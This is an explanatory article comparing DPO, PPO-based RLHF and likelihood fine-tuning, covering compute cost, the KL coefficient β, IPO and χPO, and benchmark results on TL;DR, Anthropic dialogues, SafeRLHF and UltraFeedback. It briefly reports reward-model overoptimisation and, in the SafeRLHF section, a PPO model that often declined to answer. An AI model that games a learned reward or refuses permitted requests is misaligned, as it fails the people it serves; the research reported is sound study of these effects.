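Fine-tuning on chosen responses uses the fewest computing resources, and RLHF with PPO uses by far the most. Wolfe counts four copies of the language model in memory for PPO and two for DPO.

| Method | Models in memory | Work during training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | The model in training | One response per pair through the model, forward and backward |
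| DPO | The model in training and the frozen reference model | Both responses through the model, forward and backward, and through the reference model, forward only |
| RLHF with PPO | The model in training, a value model also in training, the frozen reference model and the frozen reward model | Writing new responses token by token, scoring them and updating two models |

As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. If the responses are equally long and the prompt is short, fine-tuning on a pair takes as much computation as 3 forward passes over one response, and DPO takes as much as 8. DPO therefore needs about 2.7 times as much computation, plus the initial fine-tuning where that is necessary. PPO also requires training a reward model. The value model, or critic, estimates the expected reward for a partly written response. *A Survey of Direct Preference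 Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists newer reinforcement-learning algorithms that do without a value model, such as GRPO, so RLHF can use fewer than four copies of the model.

DPO can also train with only one model in memory. The reference model never changes, so a developer can run it over the whole dataset once, store two numbers per pair and unload it before training starts. Lambert puts the saving at 50% of peak memory, which is true if one counts only copies of the model. But the model being trained also needs memory for gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which the reference model doesn't need, so the saving is usually smaller when all parameters are trained.

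### When DPO and RLHF lead to the same model

The derivation proves that π* maximizes the probability of the preference labels. DPO training reaches π* only if the judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data is plentiful, the language model is flexible enough to represent π*, and the reference model covers the relevant responses.

RLHF with a standard reward model depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption just as much as DPO does, so a violation of that assumption does not by itself favour either method. DPO's derivation needs an assumption of this kind because $Z(x)$ cancels only if preferences depend on reward differences. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for rankings of several responses, which uses the Plackett-Luce model, a generalisation of Bradley-Terry.

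Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data both methods reach the optimum, as long as the reward model can represent the true reward and the language model can represent π*. With limited data, DPO can need more pairs. They construct a task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of a response's $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, DPO's error is at least of the order of $d/n$, while reward learning can reduce it to roughly $k\log d/n$. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these bounds differ by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants. Reward learning's advantage depends on a fitting method that explicitly limits the number of features it uses, which ordinary reward-model training does not do.

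The derivation used the flexibility assumption when it minimised over all possible distributions, but a real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO still finds the RLHF solution if the model can express the true reward as an implicit reward, up to a shift for each prompt. If it cannot, DPO finds the closest fit to the preference probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that are more common in the data, so the mix of pairs does affect the result, sometimes badly.

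Coverage concerns responses that are missing from the data. The KL penalty in RLHF applies to whatever the model generates during training, whereas the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of responses in the dataset. The proof that implicit rewards can represent any reward requires the reference model to give every response a nonzero probability, which language models do automatically. But in *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that guaranteeing DPO's performance requires a much stronger condition. For every model that training could produce, the ratio of its probability to the reference model's must stay below some constant $C$ on all responses. DPO's shortfall from the optimum is then at most proportional to $C$ times the square root of the average squared error of the implicit reward.

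This condition is in tension with the assumption that the model is flexible. A model that could represent any distribution could put all its probability on the response that is least likely under the reference model, so $C$ would be at least as large as the number of possible responses, and the guarantee would be useless. In practice, DPO has to rely on the model's limited flexibility to generalize sensibly from the pairs to other responses. Song and colleagues show that RLHF needs only a weaker form of coverage, as long as the reward model's scores are bounded, because RLHF measures the divergence on the model's own responses.

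Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also fails when the reference model favours the rejected response too strongly. But by their own formula, the RLHF optimum then favours the rejected response too. For example, with β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, the optimum shifts the log-probability difference by 10 towards the chosen response, which is not enough if the reference model favours the rejected one by 15. DPO and RLHF share this limitation because they share the objective.

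## What does the KL coefficient β control?

In RLHF, β scales a penalty computed during training from the model's own responses. PPO reduces the reward for each response by β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability of that response. If the model drifts towards text that the reference model would rarely write, the penalty on its next responses grows.

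DPO computes no divergence. β only multiplies the log-ratios of the two responses in each training pair, so it works as an exchange rate between preferences and probabilities. To predict that judges prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p$, the model has to satisfy

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

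The left side is the log-ratio gap, and the margin is β times this gap. When β is small, the model has to change its probabilities a lot to express even a mild preference. The link to the KL penalty comes from the derivation, which concerns only the optimal model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that nothing in DPO enforces the KL constraint before the model reaches that optimum.

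### The same preferences at different values of β

In the example where A and B start at 0.5 each and judges prefer A 75% of the time, the log-ratio gap at the DPO optimum is 1.10/β. At β = 1, A is therefore three times as likely as B. Halving β to 0.5 squares the odds to 9 to 1, and at β = 0.1 they are 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049 to 1.

| Training | Probability of A | KL divergence from the reference | Win rate against the reference |
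|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 5 | 0.555 | 0.01 | 51.4% |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | 0.625 | 0.03 | 53.1% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 56.3% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 60.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | over 0.9999 | 0.69 | 62.5% |

Fine-tuning on chosen responses gives the same result here as DPO with β at about 2.15. Depending on β, DPO can keep the model closer to the reference model than fine-tuning does or move it further away.

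The labels do not determine the right β. At every DPO optimum in the table, the implicit rewards predict that A wins 75% of the time and the loss is 0.562, so a developer cannot choose β by looking for the lowest loss. The choice depends on how strongly the developer wants the model to act on a preference. In this example, a smaller β always raises the win rate, because the training data reflect the judges' preferences exactly. It also makes the responses less varied. At β = 0.1 the model almost never gives B, although a quarter of judgements favour it.

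### When each pair has one label

Real datasets rarely show a preference rate of 75%. Most TL;DR pairs have a single label, so the observed rate for each pair is 100%, which the Bradley-Terry model can match only with an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss on such a pair therefore always falls as the margin widens, from 0.049 at a margin of 3 to 0.0025 at 6 and 0.00005 at 10.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that if A wins every recorded comparison with B, the optimal model gives B a probability of zero, however large β is. Collecting a few more labels often doesn't help. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, three independent labels will still all agree 44% of the time. Azar and colleagues tested DPO on three possible responses, with one label for each of the three pairs, where one response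 beat both others. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged on always giving the winning response at every value of β they tried.

RLHF has the same optimum in theory, but Azar and colleagues argue that its reward model protects it in practice. Developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the labels and its scores stay finite even where an exact fit would require infinite ones. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. When the scores are finite, β still affects the result. If the reward model scores A 3 points above B, the best model gives A a probability of 95% at β = 1 and 73% at β = 3.

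The argument applies most strictly to a model that can fit every pair independently. A language model uses the same parameters for all pairs, so opposite labels on similar pairs limit each other's margins, and training stops long before any margin becomes infinite. β does have an effect in practice, as the experiments below show, but how strongly it constrains the model depends on how long training lasts.

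Azar and colleagues' remedy is Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO). It replaces the reward in the RLHF objective with the probability that a response beats one drawn from the model that wrote the data. A probability cannot exceed 1, so it cannot overwhelm the KL penalty. They then turn this objective into a squared loss on the training pairs, where $h$ is the log-ratio gap between the chosen and rejected responses:

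$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

At β = 0.1 (the IPO paper uses τ for β), IPO's target for the gap is 5. In the earlier numerical example, the update that lowered the probability of both responses opened a gap of 8. DPO would keep widening that gap, whereas IPO would narrow it to 5.

With IPO, β still controls how far the model moves from the reference when each pair has only one label. If judges always prefer A, IPO gives it a probability of 0.62 at β = 1, 0.73 at β = 0.5 and 0.993 at β = 0.1, while DPO gives it 1 each time. If they prefer A 75% of the time, the IPO probabilities fall to 0.56, 0.62 and 0.92, because a quarter of the labels pull the gap towards the opposite target. At the same β, IPO stays much closer to the reference than DPO, so using β = 0.1 for both does not restrain them equally.

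The squared loss also has drawbacks. It sets the same target for a pair with an obvious winner as for a pair that is nearly tied. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours a rejected response by more than the target, the trained model will still favour it even after fitting the target perfectly. IPO, like DPO, uses only the training pairs and doesn't measure divergence on the model's own responses. Azar and colleagues tested IPO on toy problems with three or four possible responses and left tests on language models to later work.

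### Experiments that vary β

Rafailov and colleagues varied β on the film-review task, where a sentiment classifier supplies the true reward. They trained GPT-2-large with DPO at β = 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and with PPO at four target KL divergences. Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Plotting reward against divergence is better than comparing two single runs, because it separates the reward a method achieves at a given divergence from how much divergence its settings allow. Fine-tuning on chosen responses has no coefficient to vary, so they repeated it with different random seeds. This measured random variation between runs, but they would have needed to vary the learning rate or training length to trace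 a curve.

With a learned reward, moving further from the reference model can make a model worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Optimising too hard against a smaller model's score lowered the score from the large one. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a slight late decline in their dialogue results was the same phenomenon.

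Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of β on TL;DR summarization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch (one pass through the data), using seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, a lower β generally led to a larger KL divergence from the reference model, and the win rate first rose with the divergence and then fell.

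They fitted the win rate with a formula that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF, in which $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are constants:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence itself, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The data are therefore better evidence for a rise and a fall than for this particular formula. At a given β, the smallest model moved furthest from its reference and deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to deterioration. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so padding cannot be the only cause.

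IPO deteriorated less than the other losses and stayed closer to the reference at the same β. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw little or no over-optimisation with IPO in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Their version of the loss sets a target gap of 1/β, twice the target in Azar and colleagues' formula, so even β values for IPO are not comparable between papers.

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) looked for the best β for instruction following. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral and one on Llama 2 (Tulu 2), for up to three epochs on 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs that GPT-4 had scored. The table gives the models' length-controlled win rates against GPT-4's responses on AlpacaEval 2.

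| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | **10.46** |
| 0.01 | **16.25** | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

Both models did best with β well below 0.1, the value that earlier projects had used for them. Performance fell sharply just below the best setting. Halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 left Tulu 2 worse than before DPO, and halving it again made its output useless. Smaller values also lowered the probability of the token that ends a response, so responses grew longer. At its best β, the Mistral model wrote responses about 75% longer than before DPO.

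The best β also depends on the reference model. When Liu and colleagues trained the same Mistral model with a stronger Mistral model as the reference, the score peaked at 20.25 with β = 1, a hundred times the best β in the table. Developers therefore can't assume that the best β for one setup will be best for another.

The gradient suggests why very small values of β fail. A pair's weight falls to about 0.05 only when its margin reaches 3, which takes a log-ratio gap of 6 at β = 0.5, 30 at β = 0.1 and 600 at β = 0.005. At β = 0.005, the weight may hardly change during training, in which case DPO behaves much like unlikelihood training.

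### Training length, learning rate and fair comparisons

If the loss can always fall further, stopping training also limits how far the model moves from the reference model. In Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, the runs with weak KL constraints mostly did best after a quarter of an epoch and then declined as the divergence grew. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) varied β and training length together on the TL;DR summarization task, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4o as the judge and three random seeds. In the February 2025 version of the paper, DPO at β = 0.05 won 55.8% of comparisons after one epoch, 50.3% after two and 38.0% after four. At β = 0.005, it won 14.7% after one epoch and 0.5% after four. Judging DPO only by the four-epoch results would therefore understate how well it can summarize.

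The learning rate also limits how far the model moves, because smaller steps take it less far in the same number of updates. The DPO gradient contains β as a factor, but optimisers such as RMSprop and Adam cancel most of that factor by rescaling gradients by their recent size. Lowering β therefore does little to shorten the early steps, and it lets each preference pair keep influencing the model for longer. A low learning rate can partly compensate for a low β, while a high one can undo the benefit of a sensible β.

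Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint from before the end of the run. Azar and colleagues mention it as a way to reduce DPO's overfitting, and Liu and colleagues chose their checkpoints by the loss on held-out pairs. But Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found no strong relationship between a checkpoint's loss and its win rate, and for DPO the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted win rate hardly any better. An early checkpoint from a long run also differs from the final checkpoint of a short run, because many schedules gradually lower the learning rate and the early checkpoint has not yet been trained with the small final steps.

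An untuned β can therefore bias a comparison in either direction. If β is too large, DPO stays near its reference model and may do worse than fine-tuning on chosen responses, as at β = 5 in the two-response example. If β is too small, DPO performs so badly that almost any baseline beats it. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for TL;DR without meaningful tuning and warned that their results might underestimate DPO. Huang and colleagues treat 0.05 as standard on the same dataset.

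Changing β has reversed one published ranking of DPO and ORPO, a method that adds a preference term to likelihood training and needs no reference model. ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and looked better than DPO because Zephyr, the DPO model in that comparison, used β = 0.1 and scored 13.4. Liu and colleagues' Mistral DPO model scored above 16 at both β = 0.02 and β = 0.01. But they identified the best β from the benchmark scores, and trying more settings gives a method more chances of a lucky score. Luck is a less likely explanation here because two neighbouring values of β both beat ORPO.

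A fair comparison requires tuning β, the learning rate and the training length together for DPO, and repeating the search for each reference model. Fine-tuning on chosen responses needs an equally thorough search over learning rate and training length, because only these settings limit how far it moves the model from the reference. Researchers should choose the settings by win rate on prompts outside the final test set. They should also report response length and KL divergence from the reference, because two models with the same win rate may have moved very different distances from it.

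### Is a KL penalty strong enough?

Tuning β makes sense only if some value gives a good balance. Huang and colleagues argue that for offline training there may be no such value, because the KL divergence is the wrong measure of risk. It penalizes a response according to the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities. If a response becomes a thousand times as likely, the log-ratio is only 6.9. But a response that the reference model almost never writes is probably missing from the data, so its learned reward is close to a guess.

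"Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization" proposes penalizing the chi-squared divergence. Apart from constants, this divergence is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. The paper proves that the chi-squared divergence limits how much a learned reward's errors can grow between the reference model's responses and the trained model's. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best model under a KL penalty can make a response about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference model. Under the chi-squared penalty, the limit is about 11 times, up to a constant factor.

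Huang and colleagues illustrate the danger with four possible responses. The reference model writes a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It writes two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, 5% of the time each, and a worthless fourth response the rest of the time. Neither rare response appears in the 10 preference pairs, so the learner may well pick the wrong one as the best. If it does, DPO at β = 0.1 gives the worthless rare response a probability of 94%, and the average true reward falls from the reference model's 0.30 to 0.03. With the chi-squared penalty at the same β, that response gets 26% and the safe one 72%, for an average of 0.36. Raising β to 0.6 would largely fix DPO here, with an average of 0.34. They need a more elaborate construction to prove that DPO can fail at every β.

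Their method, χPO, changes one line of the DPO loss. Where DPO uses the log of the probability ratio $z$, χPO uses

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z$$

and also clips extreme margins. The corresponding penalty is the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. The KL part is there because the chi-squared penalty alone can drive probabilities to exactly zero, which would break the derivation.

The extra term mainly limits increases in a response's probability. Suppose β is 0.1, the rejected response keeps its probability, and the margin has to reach 0.8. The chosen response must then become about 3,000 times as likely under DPO, but only about seven times as likely under χPO. When both responses become much less likely, $z$ is close to zero for both, and the two losses are nearly the same.

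On TL;DR, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons after one epoch at β = 0.05, which is not significantly better than DPO's 55.8%. Its advantage appeared at the settings where DPO broke down. χPO won 48.0% after four epochs at the same β, and between 50.6% and 52.8% at β = 0.005. Some of this advantage reflects the different meaning of β in the two losses, since χPO stays closer to the reference model at the same value. The results show that χPO degrades less than DPO with a small β or more epochs, but give little sign that its best win rate is higher, and they come from one small model on one dataset. χPO also still needs tuning. Its best theoretical guarantee requires a β that depends on how well the data cover good responses, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to determine that value from the data.

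## Which method does better on summarisation and helpfulness data?

In most published comparisons on summarisation and helpfulness data, DPO beats its likelihood-trained baseline. Whether this is evidence for the DPO loss depends on how the researchers trained the baseline.

Most comparisons use the SFT model that DPO started from as the baseline. The DPO model has trained for longer than this baseline and on more responses, some of which may be better than anything in the SFT data. It could win for these reasons alone. A better baseline for judging the DPO loss is the same SFT model fine-tuned further on the chosen responses. Both models have then trained on the same chosen responses, so if researchers tune both equally well, any remaining gap comes from how DPO uses the rejected ones.

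The difference shows up even in the example with two responses, A and B. At β = 1, DPO beats the starting model in 56.3% of comparisons, but it beats the model fine-tuned on chosen responses in only 53.1%. The fine-tuned model, which uses no rejected responses, also beats the starting model in 53.1% of comparisons, so its margin above 50% is half of DPO's.

We can also roughly estimate how well fine-tuning on chosen summaries could do on TL;DR. By the earlier estimate, each labeler gives the majority verdict about 83% of the time, so a summary that is better than a share $u$ of its rivals wins $0.17+0.66u$ of its comparisons. If the SFT model wrote both summaries in every pair, this probability has a variance of about 0.037. By Zhang and Ranganath's formula, 50% plus twice the variance, ideal fine-tuning on chosen summaries would then win about 57% of comparisons against the SFT model. If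 DPO beats an SFT model by a similar margin, that result alone doesn't show that the rejected summaries helped.

### Summarisation

Rafailov and colleagues included both baselines in their TL;DR experiment. They started with a public SFT version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, that had been fine-tuned on human-written summaries. They then trained separate copies of it with DPO, with PPO, and by maximum likelihood on the chosen summaries. They had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with the posters' own, and told it to look for precision and conciseness.

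They repeated the test at several sampling temperatures. At a temperature of 0, a model always takes the most likely next token, and at 1 it samples from its probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO won 57%, its best result. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries did not significantly improve on the SFT model.

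This is good evidence that the rejected summaries were useful, because the two methods started from the same model and used the same pairs, and the chosen summaries alone achieved little. The result also fits the theory, because a model similar to the SFT model had written many of the summaries. The ideal gain of 7 points either did not occur or was too small to detect.

The same paper reports a human study, but the study did not test fine-tuning on chosen summaries. The analysis used answers from 24 volunteers, mostly computer-science students and recent graduates at Stanford, who each judged 25 comparisons. Each comparison paired a summary from PPO at temperature 0 with one from DPO, the SFT model or PPO at temperature 1. After ties were removed, 272 judgements remained for DPO, 122 for the SFT model and 199 for PPO at temperature 1. The paper's table labels these numbers "respondents",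 although they are counts of judgements.

| Summaries compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Judgements | Preferred by people | Preferred by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 54% |
| SFT model, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 32% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 199 | 17% | 12% |

Nobody compared DPO with the SFT model directly, but the Bradley-Terry model can estimate a win rate from their results against the same opponent. DPO would beat the SFT model about 65% of the time based on the volunteers' judgements, and 71% based on GPT-4's. GPT-4 rated the SFT summaries lower than people did, so its judgements probably exaggerate DPO's lead. The human estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 74% even if all judgements were independent, which they were not quite, because two volunteers judged each DPO comparison.

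Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, found a smaller lead for DPO with Pythia-2.8B. They fine-tuned the model on the posters' summaries for one epoch, trained it on the preference pairs for another, and asked GPT-4 to compare every method with every other. DPO beat the SFT model 58% of the time and PPO 59% of the time. The best method was their own Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which runs PPO with token-by-token rewards taken from a DPO model. It beat DPO 61% of the time and the SFT model 67% of the time.

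Each of these figures comes from only 100 posts. DPO's 58% win rate against SFT has a 95% interval of about 48% to 68%, so the experiment does not establish that DPO was better. The SFT model also beat PPO 59% of the time, whereas the Stanford volunteers preferred PPO to SFT, though not by a statistically clear margin. Zhong and colleagues' PPO run may therefore have been a weak one. Their likelihood baseline is the starting SFT model, and a 58% win rate against it is close to what ideal fine-tuning on chosen summaries could achieve.

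Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) came close to running the missing comparison in *C-3DPO*. They fine-tuned GPT-J for one epoch on the winning summaries of posts about relationships, then applied DPO and versions of it that constrain how probability moves between the two summaries in each pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the resulting summaries with the winning ones in the dataset. The paper reports only how the versions of DPO compare with each other. It doesn't give a score for the model before DPO, which would have shown what DPO adds to fine-tuning on winning summaries.

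### Helpfulness

For the Anthropic dialogues, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses and then applied DPO to that model, so the two possible baselines are the same model here. They tested on conversations with a single human message and asked GPT-4 whether the model's response or the dataset's chosen response was more helpful.

DPO was the only computationally cheap method to beat the chosen responses. Fine-tuning on those responses did not, which is unsurprising for a method that imitates them. DPO also matched or beat a much more expensive procedure, best-of-128 sampling from the fine-tuned model. (The public PPO model that they tried was no better than untuned Pythia, so they used this procedure as a stand-in for a good PPO run.)

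DPO evidently improved a model that had already trained on the chosen responses. Some of the gain could come from extra training, because the DPO model went through the dataset again after its initial fine-tuning. Continuing the likelihood training for the same number of steps would have tested this. Extra training seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, since fitting the data better only brings a likelihood-trained model closer to the chosen responses, which DPO's outputs beat.

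Individual samples also show that a model can beat the chosen responses without being a very good assistant, and that GPT-4 makes elementary mistakes as a judge. One chosen response answers "what is 7 plus 2" with "11". GPT-4 preferred it to the DPO model's response, which gave the correct sum and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". In another sample, the DPO model wrote a long account of how the United States entered the Second World War without mentioning Pearl Harbor, and GPT-4 sensibly chose the dataset's short answer.

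Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, used the same dataset with Llama-2-7B. GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts twice, in opposite orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties. DPO beat the SFT model on 53 prompts, lost on 16 and tied on 31, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance even with so few prompts. It also beat the dataset's chosen responses by 55 to 24.

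But training on preferences did not guarantee an improvement. RRHF and PRO, two other methods that learn from preferences without a reward model, were compared with the same SFT model. RRHF had 29 wins and 34 losses, and PRO had 34 wins and 33 losses. PPO did best, with 58 wins and 13 losses.

DPO's win is harder to interpret as a comparison with likelihood training, because Xu and colleagues do not state which data they used to train their SFT model for this task. If they used the chosen responses, the result supports DPO's use of the rejected ones. If they used other instruction data, DPO may have gained partly from training on the dialogues for the first time.

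Another of their experiments is more discouraging for DPO on helpfulness. They retrained the models on only the "helpful-base" part of the dataset and scored them with a separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The SFT model scored 0.532. DPO scored 0.615 when trained on the full dataset but only 0.544 when trained on the helpfulness subset, so it lost about six sevenths of its gain. PPO scored 0.602 when trained on the same subset, so the subset must have contained useful information that DPO did not use. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's drop to narrower coverage of possible responses, but the subset is also smaller, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

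### When the labels combine helpfulness and safety

Xu and colleagues also trained models on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. To merge the labels, they marked the more helpful response as chosen if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The dataset's official evaluation models scored the results. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model released by the dataset's creators, and a lower harm score is better.

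In the final comparison, DPO was much safer than the SFT model (95.8% safe responses against 52.1%) but less helpful (a score of −2.86 against −2.12). With the older Llama 1 model, DPO was again safer (93.1% against 46.5%) and less helpful (−2.70 against −2.26). Runs on other selections of the same pairs suggest that DPO itself does not cause the lower helpfulness.

| Llama-2-7B model | Helpfulness | Harm | Safe responses |
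|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −2.12 | 0.00 | 52.1% |
| DPO, all pairs | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| DPO, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| DPO, only pairs of one safe and one unsafe response | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |

The reported −2.86 comes from the last selection, in which every pair contains one safe and one unsafe response. The merging rule then never uses the helpfulness label, so the model learns only about safety. With all the pairs, DPO was both safer and more helpful than the SFT model. Removing only the pairs in which both responses were unsafe improved it further on both measures. The last selection affected PPO even more strongly. Its helpfulness fell to −8.04, and it often declined to answer.

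The lower helpfulness therefore came from how the pairs were selected, and is not evidence that the DPO loss trades helpfulness for safety. The SFT baseline is fairly strict here. The DPO runs in the table started from a model trained further on the dataset's safe responses, and the SFT model's scores suggest that it is the same model. Safe responses overlap heavily with chosen ones under the merging rule, but not completely, because a safe response can lose to a more helpful safe one.

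### UltraFeedback and later data

Later work mostly uses UltraFeedback instead of the Anthropic dialogues. As Asadi and colleagues describe, each of its 64,000 prompts has four responses from various models, which GPT-4 scores. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected one.

Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on these pairs, starting from a public SFT model. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.22% to 17.40%. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as the judge, it raised the win rate from 8.9% to 13.8%. PPO did somewhat better than DPO on both benchmarks, with 19.47% and 15.6%.

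All of these gains are relative to the starting SFT model, which is an especially weak control for UltraFeedback. There, the chosen response is the best of four, and a stronger model than the one in training may have written it. Fine-tuning on such responses could improve an SFT model much more than fine-tuning on the winners of TL;DR pairs. Without a baseline fine-tuned only on the chosen responses, we cannot tell how much of the four-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 depends on the DPO loss.

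*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, September 2026) gives some indication of what preference pairs add once a model has already trained on good responses. Three teams of scholars wrote and selected answers in Arabic and English that were consistent with an Islamic ethical framework, producing about 2,800 SFT examples and 5,400 preference pairs. In 91% of the pairs, an expert wrote the chosen response, and the rejected ones were model outputs that the experts had judged unacceptable. The SFT examples and the chosen responses come from the same curation work, so the pairs mainly add information about what to avoid.

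Sencar and colleagues added these data to an existing training pipeline for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. One model received neither set, one received only the SFT examples, and one received both. The three team leaders then judged responses to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written them. The SFT-only model beat the model with neither set in 51.3% of judgements and lost in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs had a much smaller effect. The model with both sets beat the SFT-only model in 28.0% of judgements and lost in 20.9%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.166). In the rest, the judges called a tie or rejected both responses.

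The difference was not significant for any team's prompts either. The model with both sets led by 30.7% to 30.0% on the first team's prompts, by 26.7% to 19.3% on the second's and by 26.7% to 13.3% on the third's. The judges differed more. The leader of the second team significantly preferred the model with the preference pairs, by 37.3% to 24.0%, while the leader of the first team had almost no preference (10.0% to 10.7%). Their agreement on individual prompts was barely better than chance.

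This experiment doesn't compare the two losses directly, because all three models, including the "SFT-only" one, went through a general DPO stage with about 190,000 other pairs. The expert pairs made up less than 3% of that stage. No model received the expert pairs without the expert SFT examples, so the experiment can't show the effect of the pairs alone. The results suggest that a small set of preference pairs adds little to a model already trained on expert answers of the same kind, although 150 prompts are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

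### Baselines, judges and settings

The table lists the likelihood baseline for each result.

| Study | Data and model | Likelihood baseline | Result for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | TL;DR, GPT-J | Starting SFT model, and the same model trained further on chosen summaries | 61% against the posters' summaries; no significant gain from the chosen summaries alone |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Anthropic dialogues, Pythia-2.8B | Model trained on chosen responses, from which DPO started | Only cheap method to beat the chosen responses |
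| Xu and colleagues | Anthropic dialogues, Llama-2-7B | SFT model, training data not stated | 53 wins, 31 ties, 16 losses |
| Xu and colleagues | SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | SFT model, probably trained on safe responses | Safer; more or less helpful depending on the selection of pairs |
| Zhong and colleagues | TL;DR, Pythia-2.8B | Starting SFT model | 58% against the baseline |
| Zhong and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B | Starting SFT model | 17.40% against 13.22% on AlpacaEval 2 |
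| Sencar and colleagues | Expert answers, Gemma 3 4B | Same pipeline without the expert preference pairs | 28.0% against 20.9%, not significant |

Only the TL;DR experiment with GPT-J compares DPO with a model that started from the same point and definitely trained further on the chosen responses. DPO did better, but this is a single experiment from 2023 with a model from 2021. No model in the table has more than 8 billion parameters.

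There is even less evidence from human judges. Xu and colleagues had four people judge each pair when comparing DPO with PPO, and PPO won by 45% to 29%. But they compared DPO with SFT using only GPT-4 and the reward model. For TL;DR, the human evidence that DPO beats a likelihood-trained model comes from the indirect comparison through PPO, which includes only 122 judgements of SFT summaries.

The sampling temperature can also create an apparent advantage for DPO. In the example with A and B, fine-tuning on chosen responses gives A a probability of 0.625, and DPO at β = 1 gives it 0.75. At temperature 1, the DPO model gives the better answer more often, but at temperature 0, both models always answer A. If DPO mainly raises the probability of answers that were already likely, lowering the SFT model's temperature would achieve much the same without further training.

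Zhong and colleagues sampled their TL;DR summaries at a temperature of 0.9, so their 58% may include some of this effect. But the effect cannot explain the 61% that Rafailov and colleagues found at temperature 0, or the gain on Arena-Hard, where all models also took the most likely token at each step. In these tests, DPO must have changed the models' most likely answers.

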